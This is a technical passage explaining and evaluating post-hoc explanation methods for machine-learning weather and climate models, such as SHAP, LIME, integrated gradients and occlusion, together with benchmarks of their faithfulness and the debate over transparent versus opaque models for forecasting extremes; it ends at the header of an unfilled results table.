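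Integrated gradients gave the same answer because the interaction in this example is a simple product. The two methods can differ when one input limits the other. Suppose a thunderstorm's strength equals the smaller of moisture and instability, with moisture at 1, instability at 3 and both references at zero. Integrated gradients gives moisture all the credit because moisture is smaller all along the straight path. SHAP gives each input half, because neither can produce a storm while the other is at zero. The first result is more useful to a forecaster who wants to know what is limiting the storm, and the second to one who wants to know which ingredients it needed. Sundararajan and colleagues, who designed integrated gradients, call the choice between the two results "somewhat subjective".

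SHAP belongs to a class of methods that explain a model's output as a base value plus one number per input. Lundberg and Lee proved that it is the only method in this class with three properties. Local accuracy means that the base value and the numbers add up to the output. Missingness means that an absent input gets zero. Consistency means that an input's number can't fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other inputs.

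The proof does not specify how to treat an absent input. Lundberg and Lee define f(S) as the average output given the known inputs, but this is hard to calculate, so most software assumes that the inputs are independent. This assumption matters for weather data because the inputs usually vary together. Suppose half of past days were (0, 0) and half were (1, 1), so the average score was 3. If the software assumes independence, it mixes values from different days and attributes 1.75 to the anticyclone and 1.25 to the soil. If it uses the true averages, each gets 1.5, because knowing either input reveals the other.

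Both pairs add up to 3, the amount by which today's forecast exceeds the average, but each version has a drawback. The independent version runs the model on a strong anticyclone over average soil, a combination that never occurred in these data. The version with true averages can attribute part of this difference to an input that the model ignores, because that input contains information about another input. Tests of the methods are needed to show how much such problems distort real explanations.

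### LIME and other surrogates

LIME fits a simple surrogate model around a single forecast. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the steps. The software makes many altered copies of the input, runs the opaque model on each, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. It then fits a simple model *g*, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, by minimizing

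Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where *z* is an altered copy, π(z) is its weight and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For an image, the software first divides the picture into patches and then makes copies with some of them greyed out. On a weather map, a developer could replace patches with average conditions.

In the heat example, the software can set each input to its actual value or to zero. The score is 6 with both actual values, 2 with only the anticyclone, 1 with only the dry soil and 0 with neither. Suppose the unaltered day has a weight of 1 and each input set to zero halves the weight. The best-fitting sum then has coefficients of 4 for the anticyclone and 3 for the soil, with a constant of −1.33. It gives 5.67 for the hot, dry day instead of 6, because a plain sum cannot represent the interaction between the two inputs.

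The result depends on how quickly the weights fall with distance. If all four combinations have equal weight, the coefficients are 3.5 and 2.5. If the altered copies have almost no weight compared with the original, the coefficients approach 5 and 4. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make this kind of regression reproduce SHAP exactly, and they call this version Kernel SHAP. It forces the sum to match the model's output both on the actual day and at the reference.

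With two inputs, the software can try every combination. A map with 100 patches has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, so LIME has to test a random sample of them. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Two runs on the same forecast can highlight different patches, so a developer should repeat the calculation before relying on an explanation.

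Ribeiro and colleagues note that the software can measure how well the simple model fits the altered copies and show the user the result. They also acknowledge that the choice of patches limits what an explanation can reveal. In their example, no single patch can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". A forecast that depends on the temperature contrast between two distant regions could be just as hard to explain with patches.

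Developers usually judge a global surrogate, such as a small decision tree, by how much of the variation in the opaque model's outputs it reproduces, but this measure can be misleading for extremes. A plain sum fitted to the four heat scores, with each score weighted equally, reproduces 89% of their variation. But it gives 5.25 instead of 6 on the hot, dry day, and its coefficients don't show the interaction that made the day extreme. A surrogate for a heatwave model therefore has to match the model on heatwaves as well as on average.

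### Removing, shuffling and changing inputs

Occlusion hides part of the input and measures how much the output changes:

score of a patch = f(x) − f(x with the patch replaced)

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes covering parts of a photograph in this way to find which parts a classifier needed. Higgs and colleagues report that Ham and colleagues (2023) masked patches of daily rainfall maps to see how a network estimated the global temperature. The regions they identified agreed with those from SHAP and integrated gradients. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn similarly suggest erasing all the lightning data from their radar network's input and leaving the infrared channels unchanged.

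On the hot, dry day, setting the anticyclone to zero lowers the score by 5 and setting the soil to zero lowers it by 4. These add up to 9, as with input times gradient, because removing either input also removes the interaction. Occlusion can also give too little credit. If a flood model issues a warning when either the radar or the rain gauges show heavy rain, and both do, hiding either one changes nothing, so both get zero credit even though the warning depended entirely on them.

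Permutation importance, which shuffles one input among the cases, applies a similar idea to a whole dataset:

importanceⱼ = error with input *j* shuffled − original error

Suppose the four combinations of a and b at 0 or 1 are equally common, and the heat model predicts all of them perfectly. Shuffling the anticyclone values changes them on about half the days. On those days the score is wrong by 2 if the soil is average and by 5 if it is dry, so the mean squared error rises from 0 to 7.25. Shuffling only the soil values raises it from 0 to 4.25.

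These scores describe only the model tested. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) calls this kind of measure "model reliance" and compares several models that all fit the same simulated data well. Some depended heavily on an input that others used much less. A low score for soil moisture in one heatwave model therefore doesn't show that soil moisture is unimportant for heatwaves, or even that another good model would make little use of it.

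A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would alter the result:

minimize the distance between x and x′, subject to f(x′) ≤ threshold

If the model issues a warning when the heat score is above 4, either weakening the anticyclone from 1 to 0.6 or reducing soil dryness from 1 to 0.5 would alone bring the score down to the threshold. Changing both requires a smaller adjustment to each, to about 0.73 and 0.80. This kind of explanation is easy to put into words and shows a forecaster how close the model came to not issuing the warning. However, the smallest numerical change may not be the most likely one in the atmosphere, because an anticyclone can weaken overnight while dry soil may take weeks of rain to recover.

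Climate scientists also use "counterfactual" for a scenario they choose themselves. Higgs and colleagues describe work by Jiménez-Esteve and colleagues (2025), who compared AI forecasts of heatwaves under observed conditions with forecasts with human-caused warming removed. That comparison estimates the effect of climate change on an event, not the smallest change that would have prevented a warning.

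| Method | Anticyclone | Soil | Question it answers for the hot, dry day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 5 | 4 | How fast would the score change if this input changed slightly? |
| Input times gradient | 5 | 4 | What would this input contribute if today's slope held all the way from zero? |
| Integrated gradients or SHAP, from (0, 0) | 3.5 | 2.5 | How much of the rise from 0 to 6 belongs to this input? |
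| LIME, with weights that halve | 4 | 3 | What is this input's coefficient in a simple sum that imitates the model nearby? |
| Occlusion | 5 | 4 | How far would the score fall without this input? |
| Counterfactual, for a score of 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | What value of this input alone would cancel the warning? |

### How the reference input sets the question

All the attributions above compare the hot, dry day with average conditions. Suppose a forecaster wants to compare it with a day last week, when the anticyclone was just as strong but the soil was of average dryness. The reference is then (1, 0), where the score is 2. Both SHAP and integrated gradients now give 4 to the soil and 0 to the anticyclone, which can't explain the difference between the two days because it was the same on both. The anticyclone still matters to the forecast, since without it the dry soil would have added only 1 point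 instead of 4.

*Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) gave the first clear demonstration of this in the geosciences. It used 80 simulations of the climate from 1850 to 2100, which differed in their natural year-to-year variations. A network predicted each year's global temperature, averaged over all 80 simulations, from a map of that year's temperatures in a single simulation. To do this, it had to separate the climate's response to outside influences, such as greenhouse gases, from natural variations like El Niño. Its average error was 0.068°C on simulations it had not seen.

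They then explained one output, the 15.4°C that the network gave for a simulated map of 2022, using four different references.

| Reference input | Network's output for the reference | Difference to explain | Regions that contributed most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0°C | +15.4°C | Most of the globe between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
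| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

With a reference of zero, the explanation attributes the Earth's being above freezing point mostly to the warmth of the tropics and subtropics. With the average of 1850–1880 as the reference, it shows which regions led the network to identify 2022 as warmer than the nineteenth century. The Himalayas are prominent in this explanation but barely visible in the first. With 2025 as the reference, the method attributed little to the tropical Pacific, even though the simulation had a strong El Niño–type pattern there that year. Mamalakis and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had learned to ignore such natural variations.

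Integrated gradients and a version of SHAP gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same reference. The researchers think this is probably because the network was small and the task nearly linear, so the agreement may not hold for more complicated models. Still, the result shows that changing the reference can alter the map far more than changing the method. If SHAP and integrated gradients are run with different references, any disagreement between them may come entirely from the references.

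Input times gradient always uses zero as its reference, which is easy to overlook. What zero means depends on how the developer prepared the data. For temperature in kelvin, it means absolute zero. If the developer subtracted the mean from each input, zero means the average state, which is often a sensible reference.

But an average may not be a realistic state. In Lorenz-63, it lies between the two lobes. When Higgs and colleagues used an extreme state on the far left of one lobe as the reference, importance grew towards the opposite lobe. When they applied SHAP with references close to each state they were explaining, the result looked much more like saliency. This makes sense because comparing a state with a nearly identical one is close to measuring the effect of a small change.

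SHAP can also use a set of references, such as a sample of past days. Under the usual assumption of independent inputs, the result is the average of the attributions from each day. Using (0, 0) and (1, 0) together in the heat example gives 1.75 for the anticyclone and 3.25 for the soil. This avoids relying on one unusual day, but it combines two comparisons, and a forecaster may find the result harder to interpret than either comparison alone.

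For a forecast of a continuous quantity, Mahendran and colleagues suggest stating the reference in the question, for example by asking why the wind is 10 m/s as opposed to the local reference value of 5 m/s. For an extreme event, a forecaster could compare the forecast with the average for the date, with yesterday's forecast for the same day, or with an ensemble member that kept the temperature below the warning threshold. The last comparison could show what separates a dangerous outcome from a mild one. Mamalakis and colleagues say that models that sort weather into classes have less need for a stated reference, because the classes already define the alternatives. They recommend a single reference that favours none of the classes.

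### What the methods cost

Saliency, input times gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation each need one forward and one backward pass through the network, however many inputs it has. Integrated gradients repeats the gradient calculation 20 to 300 times. Occlusion needs an extra forward pass for every patch, so a map with 400 patches takes 400 extra passes.

Exact SHAP takes far more computation, because the number of input combinations doubles with each added input. A model with 24 inputs has 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, combinations. The wildfire networks of Vu and colleagues have 24 inputs on each of 30 days. If each daily value counts as a separate input, there are 720, and the number of combinations has 217 digits.

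For large models, developers use shortcuts to compute SHAP values instead of trying every combination of inputs. Kernel SHAP runs the model on a sample of the combinations. Deep SHAP calculates the values for small parts of a neural network and passes them back through the layers. This is much faster but only approximate. Tree SHAP uses the structure of decision trees to get exact values quickly. Developers can also treat related inputs as one, for example by combining the 30 daily values of each wildfire input. That brings the number of combinations back to 16.8 million and avoids mixing Monday's humidity with a reference value for Tuesday's, but the explanation no longer shows which day mattered.

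LIME's running time depends on the number of altered copies and the speed of the model. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees, which took less than three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from an image network took about ten minutes.

Gradient methods do not work for every model. A random forest's output changes only when an input crosses a threshold in one of its trees, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. This is one reason developers of tree-based hazard models usually turn to SHAP or permutation importance.

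The number of outputs also matters for a global AI weather model, because each backward pass covers only one chosen number. Explaining each of a million output values separately would take a million backward passes. Explaining their average over a region takes only one, but if a change in the initial state warms half the region and cools the other half, the two effects can cancel and the explanation will show almost nothing.

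## Can post-hoc explanations be trusted?

Explanations are much harder to check than forecasts, which can be compared with the weather that follows. If SHAP attributes 2°C of a forecast heatwave to dry soil, no later observation will show whether the network relied on the soil that much. Researchers have often judged explanations by whether they make physical sense, but this tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to how the network made its forecast.

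### Problems with known answers

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, therefore invented a prediction problem in which they knew how much each input contributed. They generated a million maps of sea surface temperature anomalies at 458 grid points, with the same correlations between places as in the real ocean. The quantity to predict was a sum with one term for each grid point:

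y = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Each C is a line with several bends that passes through zero when the anomaly is zero, so its value is the grid point's true contribution relative to average temperatures. A neural network trained to predict *y* from the maps explained 99% of the variance in *y*, so its computation should be close to the formula.

Across 100,000 test maps, the scores from input times gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and the basic rule of relevance propagation had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the true contributions. For saliency, the correlation was almost zero because saliency measures sensitivity (how much the output changes when an input changes), while the benchmark tests attribution (how much each input contributes to the output). If a grid point has a slope of 0.5 and an anomaly of −2, its sensitivity is +0.5 but its contribution is −1. Cool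 anomalies are as common as warm ones, so sensitivity and contribution have opposite signs about half the time.

The team also fitted a linear regression, which explained only 65% of the variance. Input times gradient gives the exact contributions in a linear model, so these explanations were perfectly faithful to the model. Their average correlation with the truth was still only about 0.55, because the model was wrong. A benchmark like this therefore measures the model's errors along with the explanation's, unless the model is nearly perfect.

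In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) built a second benchmark for convolutional networks, which look for patterns in images and maps. The network had to decide whether circles or squares covered more of a picture, and it was right more than 99% of the time. Relative to a blank picture, every pixel in a circle counts towards "circles" and every pixel in a square counts against it.

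| Method | Correlation with the truth, ocean temperatures | Correlation with the truth, shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient, or basic relevance propagation | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Occlusion | about 0.8 | not tested |
| Deep SHAP | not tested | 0.5–0.6 |
| Relevance propagation, alpha-1-beta-0 rule | about 0.6 in one example, ignoring signs | 0.1–0.2 |
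| Relevance propagation, composite rule | not tested | 0.8–0.9 |

The figures for shapes come from a few example pictures, but the composite rule also ranked first and alpha-1-beta-0 last across many more pictures. The composite rule uses alpha-1-beta-0 in the convolutional layers and the basic rule in the others. On its own, alpha-1-beta-0 gave positive credit to both circles and squares. In the ocean benchmark, it indicated that the Atlantic had raised an output that it had lowered. Methods that did well on the ocean maps were mediocre on the shapes, so a method's good score on one network is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

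Next, the team subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network's first layer so that its outputs stayed the same. Converting temperatures from kelvin to Celsius shifts weather data similarly. Input times gradient, integrated gradients and most relevance rules now attributed nothing to the inside of the shapes, because those pixels had become zeros. Although nobody had chosen a new reference, the shift had changed it from a blank picture to a completely filled one.

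The same group also explained a deeper network that counts atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air that can bring extreme rain. Saliency, input times gradient and integrated gradients all produced maps that looked like random noise. This is a known problem in deep networks, called gradient shattering, in which the gradient varies erratically from one pixel to the next. A saliency map shows the network's exact gradient, so a noisy map can be faithful to the network and still be useless to a forecaster.

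### A forecast system with known equations

In both benchmarks the right answer is a sum of separate contributions. Weather has many interactions, such as the one between dry soil and an anticyclone, where the effect of one input depends on another. Higgs and colleagues therefore ran their test on Lorenz-63, whose equations multiply the variables together:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

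dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Their network forecasts *x*, *y* and *z* 0.25 time units ahead from their current values, with an R² of 0.9999 (99.99% of the variance explained). Since the equations are known, the researchers could calculate how much each forecast variable truly depends on each initial variable. The result is a set of nine derivatives, called J, for every state.

Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) had argued in *Finding the right XAI method* that methods based on different mathematics would each need a different correct answer. Higgs and colleagues built those answers by taking the formula behind each family of methods and replacing the network's derivatives with the true derivatives.

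| Family | Methods tested | Correct answer from the equations |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Saliency | J |
| Attribution with a built-in reference | Input times gradient, relevance propagation | input × J |
| Attribution with a chosen reference | Integrated gradients, SHAP | (input − reference) × average of J on the path between them |

The sizes of the scores had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching answer and 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one, except under the alpha-1-beta-0 rule, which fitted poorly even within its own family. Comparing signs was a less demanding test, since they agreed 90–100% of the time with the matching answer but also 65–76% of the time with a mismatched one. So if saliency and SHAP highlight different parts of a storm, that alone doesn't show that either is wrong.

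The experiment can't show which family of methods is best, because it tests each method against a correct answer calculated with the same kind of formula. A formula that divided credit badly among the inputs would still match that answer. The results for saliency are the easiest to interpret because saliency is the network's exact derivative, so any difference from the true derivative is an error in the network, not in the explanation.

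### Good forecasts from wrong sensitivities

Explanations tended to agree less with the equations in states where the network forecast better. Higgs and colleagues measured how unevenly the system stretches small changes in different directions. This unevenness is greatest in the unstable region between the two lobes. As it increased, explanation errors fell for six of the seven methods, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80, while forecast errors tended to rise, though the correlation was only 0.23.

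They reason that small errors grow quickly between the lobes, so a network can forecast well there only if its sensitivities are roughly right. Inside a lobe, errors stay small, and many different sets of sensitivities produce almost the same forecast. Training rewards accurate forecasts, so it does little to correct wrong sensitivities there.

Part of the trend may come from how the team measured agreement, using the angle between the two sets of scores. Suppose the network gets one derivative wrong by 1. If the true derivatives are (10, 0) and the network has (10, 1), the error on this measure is 0.005. If they are (1, 0) and the network has (1, 1), the error is 0.29. The same mistake therefore counts for less between the lobes, where the true sensitivities are largest. Even so, the result shows that a very accurate network can have the wrong sensitivities. If the trend also holds for real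 weather, forecasters should be more suspicious of explanations for a settled, predictable heatwave than for a volatile storm. Higgs and colleagues say that nobody has tested this on operational models.

Lorenz-63 is also a best case. It has only three inputs, so SHAP needs just eight combinations of them, and the researchers could generate as much training data as they liked. Most importantly, they knew the true derivatives exactly. For the real atmosphere, the nearest equivalent is the adjoint of a physics-based model, which is approximate. Researchers have still used adjoints to check AI models on a few real storms.

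### Correlated inputs

Neighbouring points on a weather map usually have similar values, and this correlation can make explanations vary. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) point out two reasons in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*: an explanation method may score correlated inputs inaccurately, and different networks may learn to use different inputs. One network might rely on the temperature at one grid point and another on the temperature at the next. Both would forecast equally well, but faithful explanations of them would differ.

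To find out which matters more, the team extended the ocean benchmark to nine versions with increasingly strong correlations. For each version and training set size, from 1,000 to a million maps, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, 360 in total. They then explained the networks with input times gradient and SHAP.

Stronger correlations made the explanations' agreement with the true contributions much less consistent, though they did not lower it on average. With smaller training sets, some explanations matched closely and others poorly, but most of this spread disappeared with a million training maps. Separate tests of faithfulness gave similar scores however strong the correlations were, so Krell and colleagues conclude that the methods described the networks fairly accurately and that the networks had learned different things. This matters for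 extremes because a model of record heat or major floods has far fewer than a million cases to learn from.

When the ten networks' explanations in the experiment agreed with each other, they also tended to agree with the truth. A developer could therefore check explanations without a known answer by training several copies of a model and treating any pattern that appears in only one of them as a peculiarity of that copy. LIME's explanations showed practically no agreement with the truth in the same benchmark, and the team left the method out of the main analysis.

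### Inputs that cannot exist

SHAP has a further problem with correlated inputs, because it mixes values from the forecast day with values from the reference. Suppose two networks forecast the chance of a thunderstorm from the temperature and the dew point. The dew point measures moisture and in practice can't be higher than the temperature. Today the temperature is 30°C and the dew point is 24°C, and the reference is a real day with a temperature of 10°C and a dew point of 5°C.

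| Temperature | Dew point | Possible? | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 5°C | Yes | 5% | 5% |
| 30°C | 5°C | Yes | 15% | 15% |
| 30°C | 24°C | Yes | 60% | 60% |
| 10°C | 24°C | No | 10% | 90% |

Air in the last row would have a relative humidity of about 240%. No training case looks like that, so training didn't determine the networks' output for it, but SHAP still uses that output. For network A, SHAP attributes 30 percentage points to temperature and 25 to moisture. For network B, it attributes −10 to temperature and +65 to moisture. The two networks make the same forecast for every physically possible combination in the table, yet SHAP shows heat raising the risk of a storm in network A and lowering it in network B.

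Integrated gradients avoids this mistake because the midpoint between the two days, 20°C with a dew point of 14.5°C, is ordinary air. Moving all the inputs together also preserves simple proportional relationships, such as the approximate balance between wind and pressure gradients. But it doesn't preserve the shape of weather systems, so the path between two storm maps can still pass through weather that never happens.

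Researchers don't yet know how much this distorts explanations of realistic models, according to Higgs and colleagues. SHAP performed well in the benchmark with correlated ocean temperatures, but that was a mild test because the true formula adds up separate contributions. If the network has learned that formula, an impossible combination doesn't distort the explanation. In the thunderstorm example, the effect of heat depends on moisture, so the impossible case can completely change the answer.

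### Scoring explanations without a known answer

For real forecasts, researchers have to test other properties of an explanation. A common test of faithfulness replaces some of the inputs and checks whether the output changes as much as their scores imply:

faithfulness = correlation between Σ aᵢ and f(x) − f(x with the set S replaced)

Here aᵢ is the score of input *i*, and S is the set of inputs that the sum covers. Krell and colleagues replaced 50 random grid points with average values, repeated this 30 times for each map, and calculated the correlation across the repeats.

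This test shares some weaknesses with the methods it is used to evaluate. Replacing some grid points but not their neighbours can create impossible weather. If two inputs carry the same information, replacing only one may change nothing, and an explanation that correctly credits both will then score worse. In a related test, researchers delete the highest-scoring inputs first and measure how quickly the model's performance drops. Mamalakis and colleagues note that this can rank methods, but even the top-ranked method may have failed to identify the inputs that mattered most. Retraining a model on only the inputs that SHAP ranks highest can show that they are enough for a good forecast, but not that the model used them correctly.

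Bommer and colleagues compared methods on faithfulness and four other properties. An explanation is robust if it changes little when the input changes slightly. It passes a randomisation test if it changes when researchers scramble the network's weights, as it should if it depends on what the network learned. It does well on complexity if it gives most of the importance to a few inputs, and on localisation if the inputs it rates as important lie in a region that the researchers expect to matter.

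Bommer and colleagues trained two types of network to identify the decade of a simulated yearly temperature map, then compared each explanation with random scores. Integrated gradients, relevance propagation and input times gradient did well on robustness, faithfulness and complexity but worse on randomisation. Saliency and its variants were about as robust and better on randomisation, but worse on faithfulness and complexity. Several results depended on the type of network, so the researchers recommend repeating the comparison for each new task.

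A ranking like this depends on which properties the user cares about, and some of them have little to do with faithfulness. For example, a faithful explanation will be complex if the network uses the whole map. Localisation scores are higher when an explanation matches expectations, so they are closer to a test of plausibility. Saliency's low faithfulness score is unsurprising, because saliency measures the effect of changing an input slightly, while the test measures the effect of removing it.

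Robustness is a doubtful requirement in a chaotic system. Near the boundary between the lobes of Lorenz-63, a tiny change to the input can alter the true sensitivities, and an explanation that stayed the same would then be robust but wrong. Some methods average the gradients over many copies of the input with random noise added, which produces steadier maps but could blur this kind of boundary. Robustness is a more reasonable aim for Bommer and colleagues' task, since the warming that separates one decade from another is gradual.

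A fairer test would be whether the explanation changes when the forecast and its sensitivities don't. The clearest case is repeating a method on the same input. When Krell and colleagues ran SHAP with 1,000 or 5,000 evaluations of the network, the scores changed between runs, but they were stable at 10,000. Chaos can't explain these changes, because the weather and the network were the same in every run.

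### Bad explanations and bad models

A strange explanation can mean that the explanation method misdescribed a sound model, or that it accurately described a model that learned the wrong thing. Expert judgement alone can't separate the two, but developers need to know which has happened because they should change the method in the first case and fix the model in the second.

| Model | Explanation | What an expert may see | Possible mistake |
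|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Faithful | A real effect that is new to the expert | Dismissing a discovery as an error |
| Sound | Unfaithful | An odd pattern | Rejecting a good model |
| Wrong | Faithful | An odd pattern, or a familiar one in the wrong situation | Blaming the method and trying others until one looks right |
| Wrong | Unfaithful | A familiar pattern | Trusting a bad model |

FogNet, a neural network that forecasts coastal fog, shows how a flawed model can appear sound. Krell, Kamangir and Collins found in *Aggregating XAI methods for insights into geoscience models* that FogNet used sensible relationships and forecast well overall. But it also relied on patterns associated with the most common type of fog to forecast every other type. A meteorologist who looked only at typical cases would have recognised those patterns and approved of the model. The researchers saw the fault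 only when they considered the less common types.

The network that counts atmospheric rivers would also be easy to approve. For a day with two of them, the clearest explanations highlighted the winds along both. Mamalakis and colleagues say this may make the model more trustworthy. But the network chose correctly between none, one, and two or more rivers only 62% of the time, and a convincing explanation of one correct answer doesn't show what went wrong in the other 38% of cases.

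Rerunning the models can separate the two errors better than looking at maps. Suppose saliency implies that slightly deepening a low-pressure system would strengthen the wind by 1 m/s. The developer can make that change and rerun the network. If the wind barely changes, the explanation is unfaithful. If it strengthens by 1 m/s, the explanation has passed this test, and the developer can make the same change in a physics-based model. If the wind in that model responds very differently, the network has probably learned the wrong relationship.

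A weather service might use explanations to judge how much each observing system improves its forecasts, and so where to spend money. Mahendran and colleagues advise against basing such decisions on explanations alone, because the same prediction may have more than one explanation. Narayanan and Bergen similarly warn that scientific conclusions drawn from explanations need rigorous hypothesis testing before anyone relies on them.

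### How well do the remedies work?

Grouping correlated inputs has the best experimental support. In the ocean benchmark, scoring two-by-two blocks of grid points instead of single points substantially improved SHAP's agreement with the truth. Scoring single points and then adding up the scores in each block worked almost as well, so the improvement came mostly from ignoring small differences in which neighbouring point each network used, rather than from making SHAP more accurate.

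Grouping can also mislead. *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* reports that explanations of FogNet were highly sensitive to how the researchers divided up the map, and that relying on a single division was misleading. Square blocks also miss correlations between distant places, such as those caused by El Niño. The paper recommends comparing several groupings, since each one tests something different about the model. For models with a short list of inputs, developers can remove correlated ones before training. Higgs and colleagues describe a model of monsoon storms whose developers removed inputs until no two had a correlation of 0.5 or more. Removing correlated inputs would be impractical for a whole weather map.

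Stating the reference input takes no extra work and prevents people from misreading an attribution. Higgs and colleagues also recommend choosing a realistic reference, such as a past state or another member of the ensemble, but their experiment didn't measure whether this makes explanations more faithful. A realistic reference can still lead to impossible inputs. Both days in the thunderstorm example were real, and mixing them produced the impossible input. Treating temperature and dew point as one group would have prevented this, but the explanation would no longer have separated heat from moisture.

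Mamalakis and colleagues recommend applying several methods and interpreting the results together, because none was best in every setting. This helps only if the methods could have disagreed. Input times gradient and the basic rule of relevance propagation are often the same calculation, in which case their agreement is no evidence. Agreement between SHAP and occlusion when both use the same reference is stronger evidence, although both can create impossible inputs.

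Comparing several networks tests whether a pattern belongs to the weather or to one particular model, which comparing methods can't do. So far the evidence comes from a benchmark with a simple additive formula, and Krell and colleagues say that others need to repeat the test with different data and network designs. Training ten copies of a small hazard model takes little computing power, but few organisations could train ten copies of a global AI weather model.

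## Does a transparent model forecast extremes less accurately?

Developers could avoid many problems with post-hoc explanations by building a transparent model instead. Many choose an opaque one because they expect it to forecast better. Vu and colleagues say that studies of extreme weather mostly use post-hoc methods because the best-performing models are often opaque. Few studies have compared the two kinds of model directly, and their results depend on the amount of data, the choice of inputs and how far ahead the model forecasts.

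### Rudin's case against the trade-off

The belief that accurate models must be hard to interpret predates deep learning. Rudin (2025) writes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the statistician Leo Breiman made this argument in 2001 and gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. In 2016 DARPA, a US defence research agency, illustrated the idea with a chart in which accuracy falls as models become easier to explain. Rudin points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the chart was not based on data and had no units on its axes.

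Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that simple and complex methods tend to perform about equally well when each input is already a meaningful quantity, such as wind shear in a storm model. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring contest told entrants to build an opaque model and explain it afterwards, but Rudin's team won a prize with a transparent additive model. She reports that the transparent and opaque models performed equally well on those data.

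She also argues that people improve a model faster when they can read it. Her team tried to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid from messy records, some more than a century old. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But engineers could comment on the readable models, and this exposed faults in the data. Correcting those faults improved the predictions significantly, a benefit that comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset doesn't measure.

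Her third reason is the Rashomon effect, Breiman's name for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. If there are many good models, at least one of them is probably simple. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that this is most likely when the outcomes are noisy, meaning that much of the result can't be predicted from the inputs. Complex models then do worse on new cases, so analysts turn to simpler ones, a large share of which perform about as well as the best.

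A rough calculation shows how noise and sample size work together. In ordinary regression, fitting *p* extra coefficients to *n* cases increases the expected squared error on new cases by about

σ² · p / n

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose a complex model has 500 more coefficients than a simple one, and with unlimited data would reduce the squared error by 3. With a noise variance of 30 and 10,000 cases, the extra coefficients cost 1.5, so the complex model wins. If the noise variance rises to 90, they cost 4.5 and the simple model wins. The simple model also wins if the noise stays at 30 but there are only 2,500 cases, because the cost is then 6. Deep networks do not follow this formula exactly, but they face the same problem.

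Rudin says that linear models are often too simple, and that additive models and carefully optimised trees better show what a transparent model can do. She accepts that complex networks dominate in image recognition and language, where there is little noise. For example, the correct label for a photograph of a chair doesn't vary. Weather outcomes are uncertain, like grid failures, but the inputs to a forecast are often maps, which resemble photographs. Her argument therefore doesn't show whether a transparent or a complex model will forecast an extreme better.

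### Four models of French heatwaves

Lovo and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-off in a Hierarchy of Machine Learning Models*, examined this question for two-week heatwaves over France. They used the summers from a 1,000-year climate simulation and kept the last 200 years for testing. They divided the first 800 years into five parts and trained each model five times, using a different part each time to check its settings.

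Every model receives two maps for the current day. One shows how far the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface is from normal across the Northern Hemisphere, with high values under an anticyclone. The other shows soil moisture over France. Each model returns a bell-shaped distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, for the average temperature anomaly over France in the next 14 days. Extreme heatwaves are the hottest 5% of these periods, which are at least 3.11°C warmer than normal.

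The simplest model, the Gaussian approximation, is a linear regression:

μ = M·X, with σ constant

Here *X* is the list of all the values on both maps, and *M* is an equally long list of weights. Training penalises sharp differences between neighbouring weights so that a person can read *M* as a smooth map of where high pressure or dry soil favours heat.

The second model, which the researchers call an intrinsically interpretable neural network, computes the same kind of weighted sum but passes the result through a small neural network to get μ and σ. Only one number enters the small network, so a person can plot its whole behaviour as two curves, one for μ and one for σ.

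The scattering network first measures ripples in the pressure map by comparing it with short waves, called wavelets, of three widths and eight orientations. It records how strongly each wavelet matches the map at each place, then averages the results over blocks of eight by eight grid points. This gives 24 maps of ripple strength, plus a blurred copy of the original. The forecast uses weighted sums of these values and the soil moisture. A formula fixes the wavelets in advance, so training sets only the weights.

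The fourth model is an ordinary convolutional network, which learns its own filters and combines them across several layers. It has about 684,000 trainable parameters, compared with 27,425 for the Gaussian approximation and 19,930 for the scattering network.

The scores below show the improvement over a forecast based on climatology alone, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no improvement. The columns for all temperatures measure how well the whole forecast distribution matched the outcome, and those for the hottest 5% measure how good the forecast probability of an extreme heatwave was. Lovo and colleagues repeated the experiment with only 80 years of data for training and checking, closer to the length of real weather records.

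| Model | All temperatures, 800 years | Hottest 5%, 800 years | All temperatures, 80 years | Hottest 5%, 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
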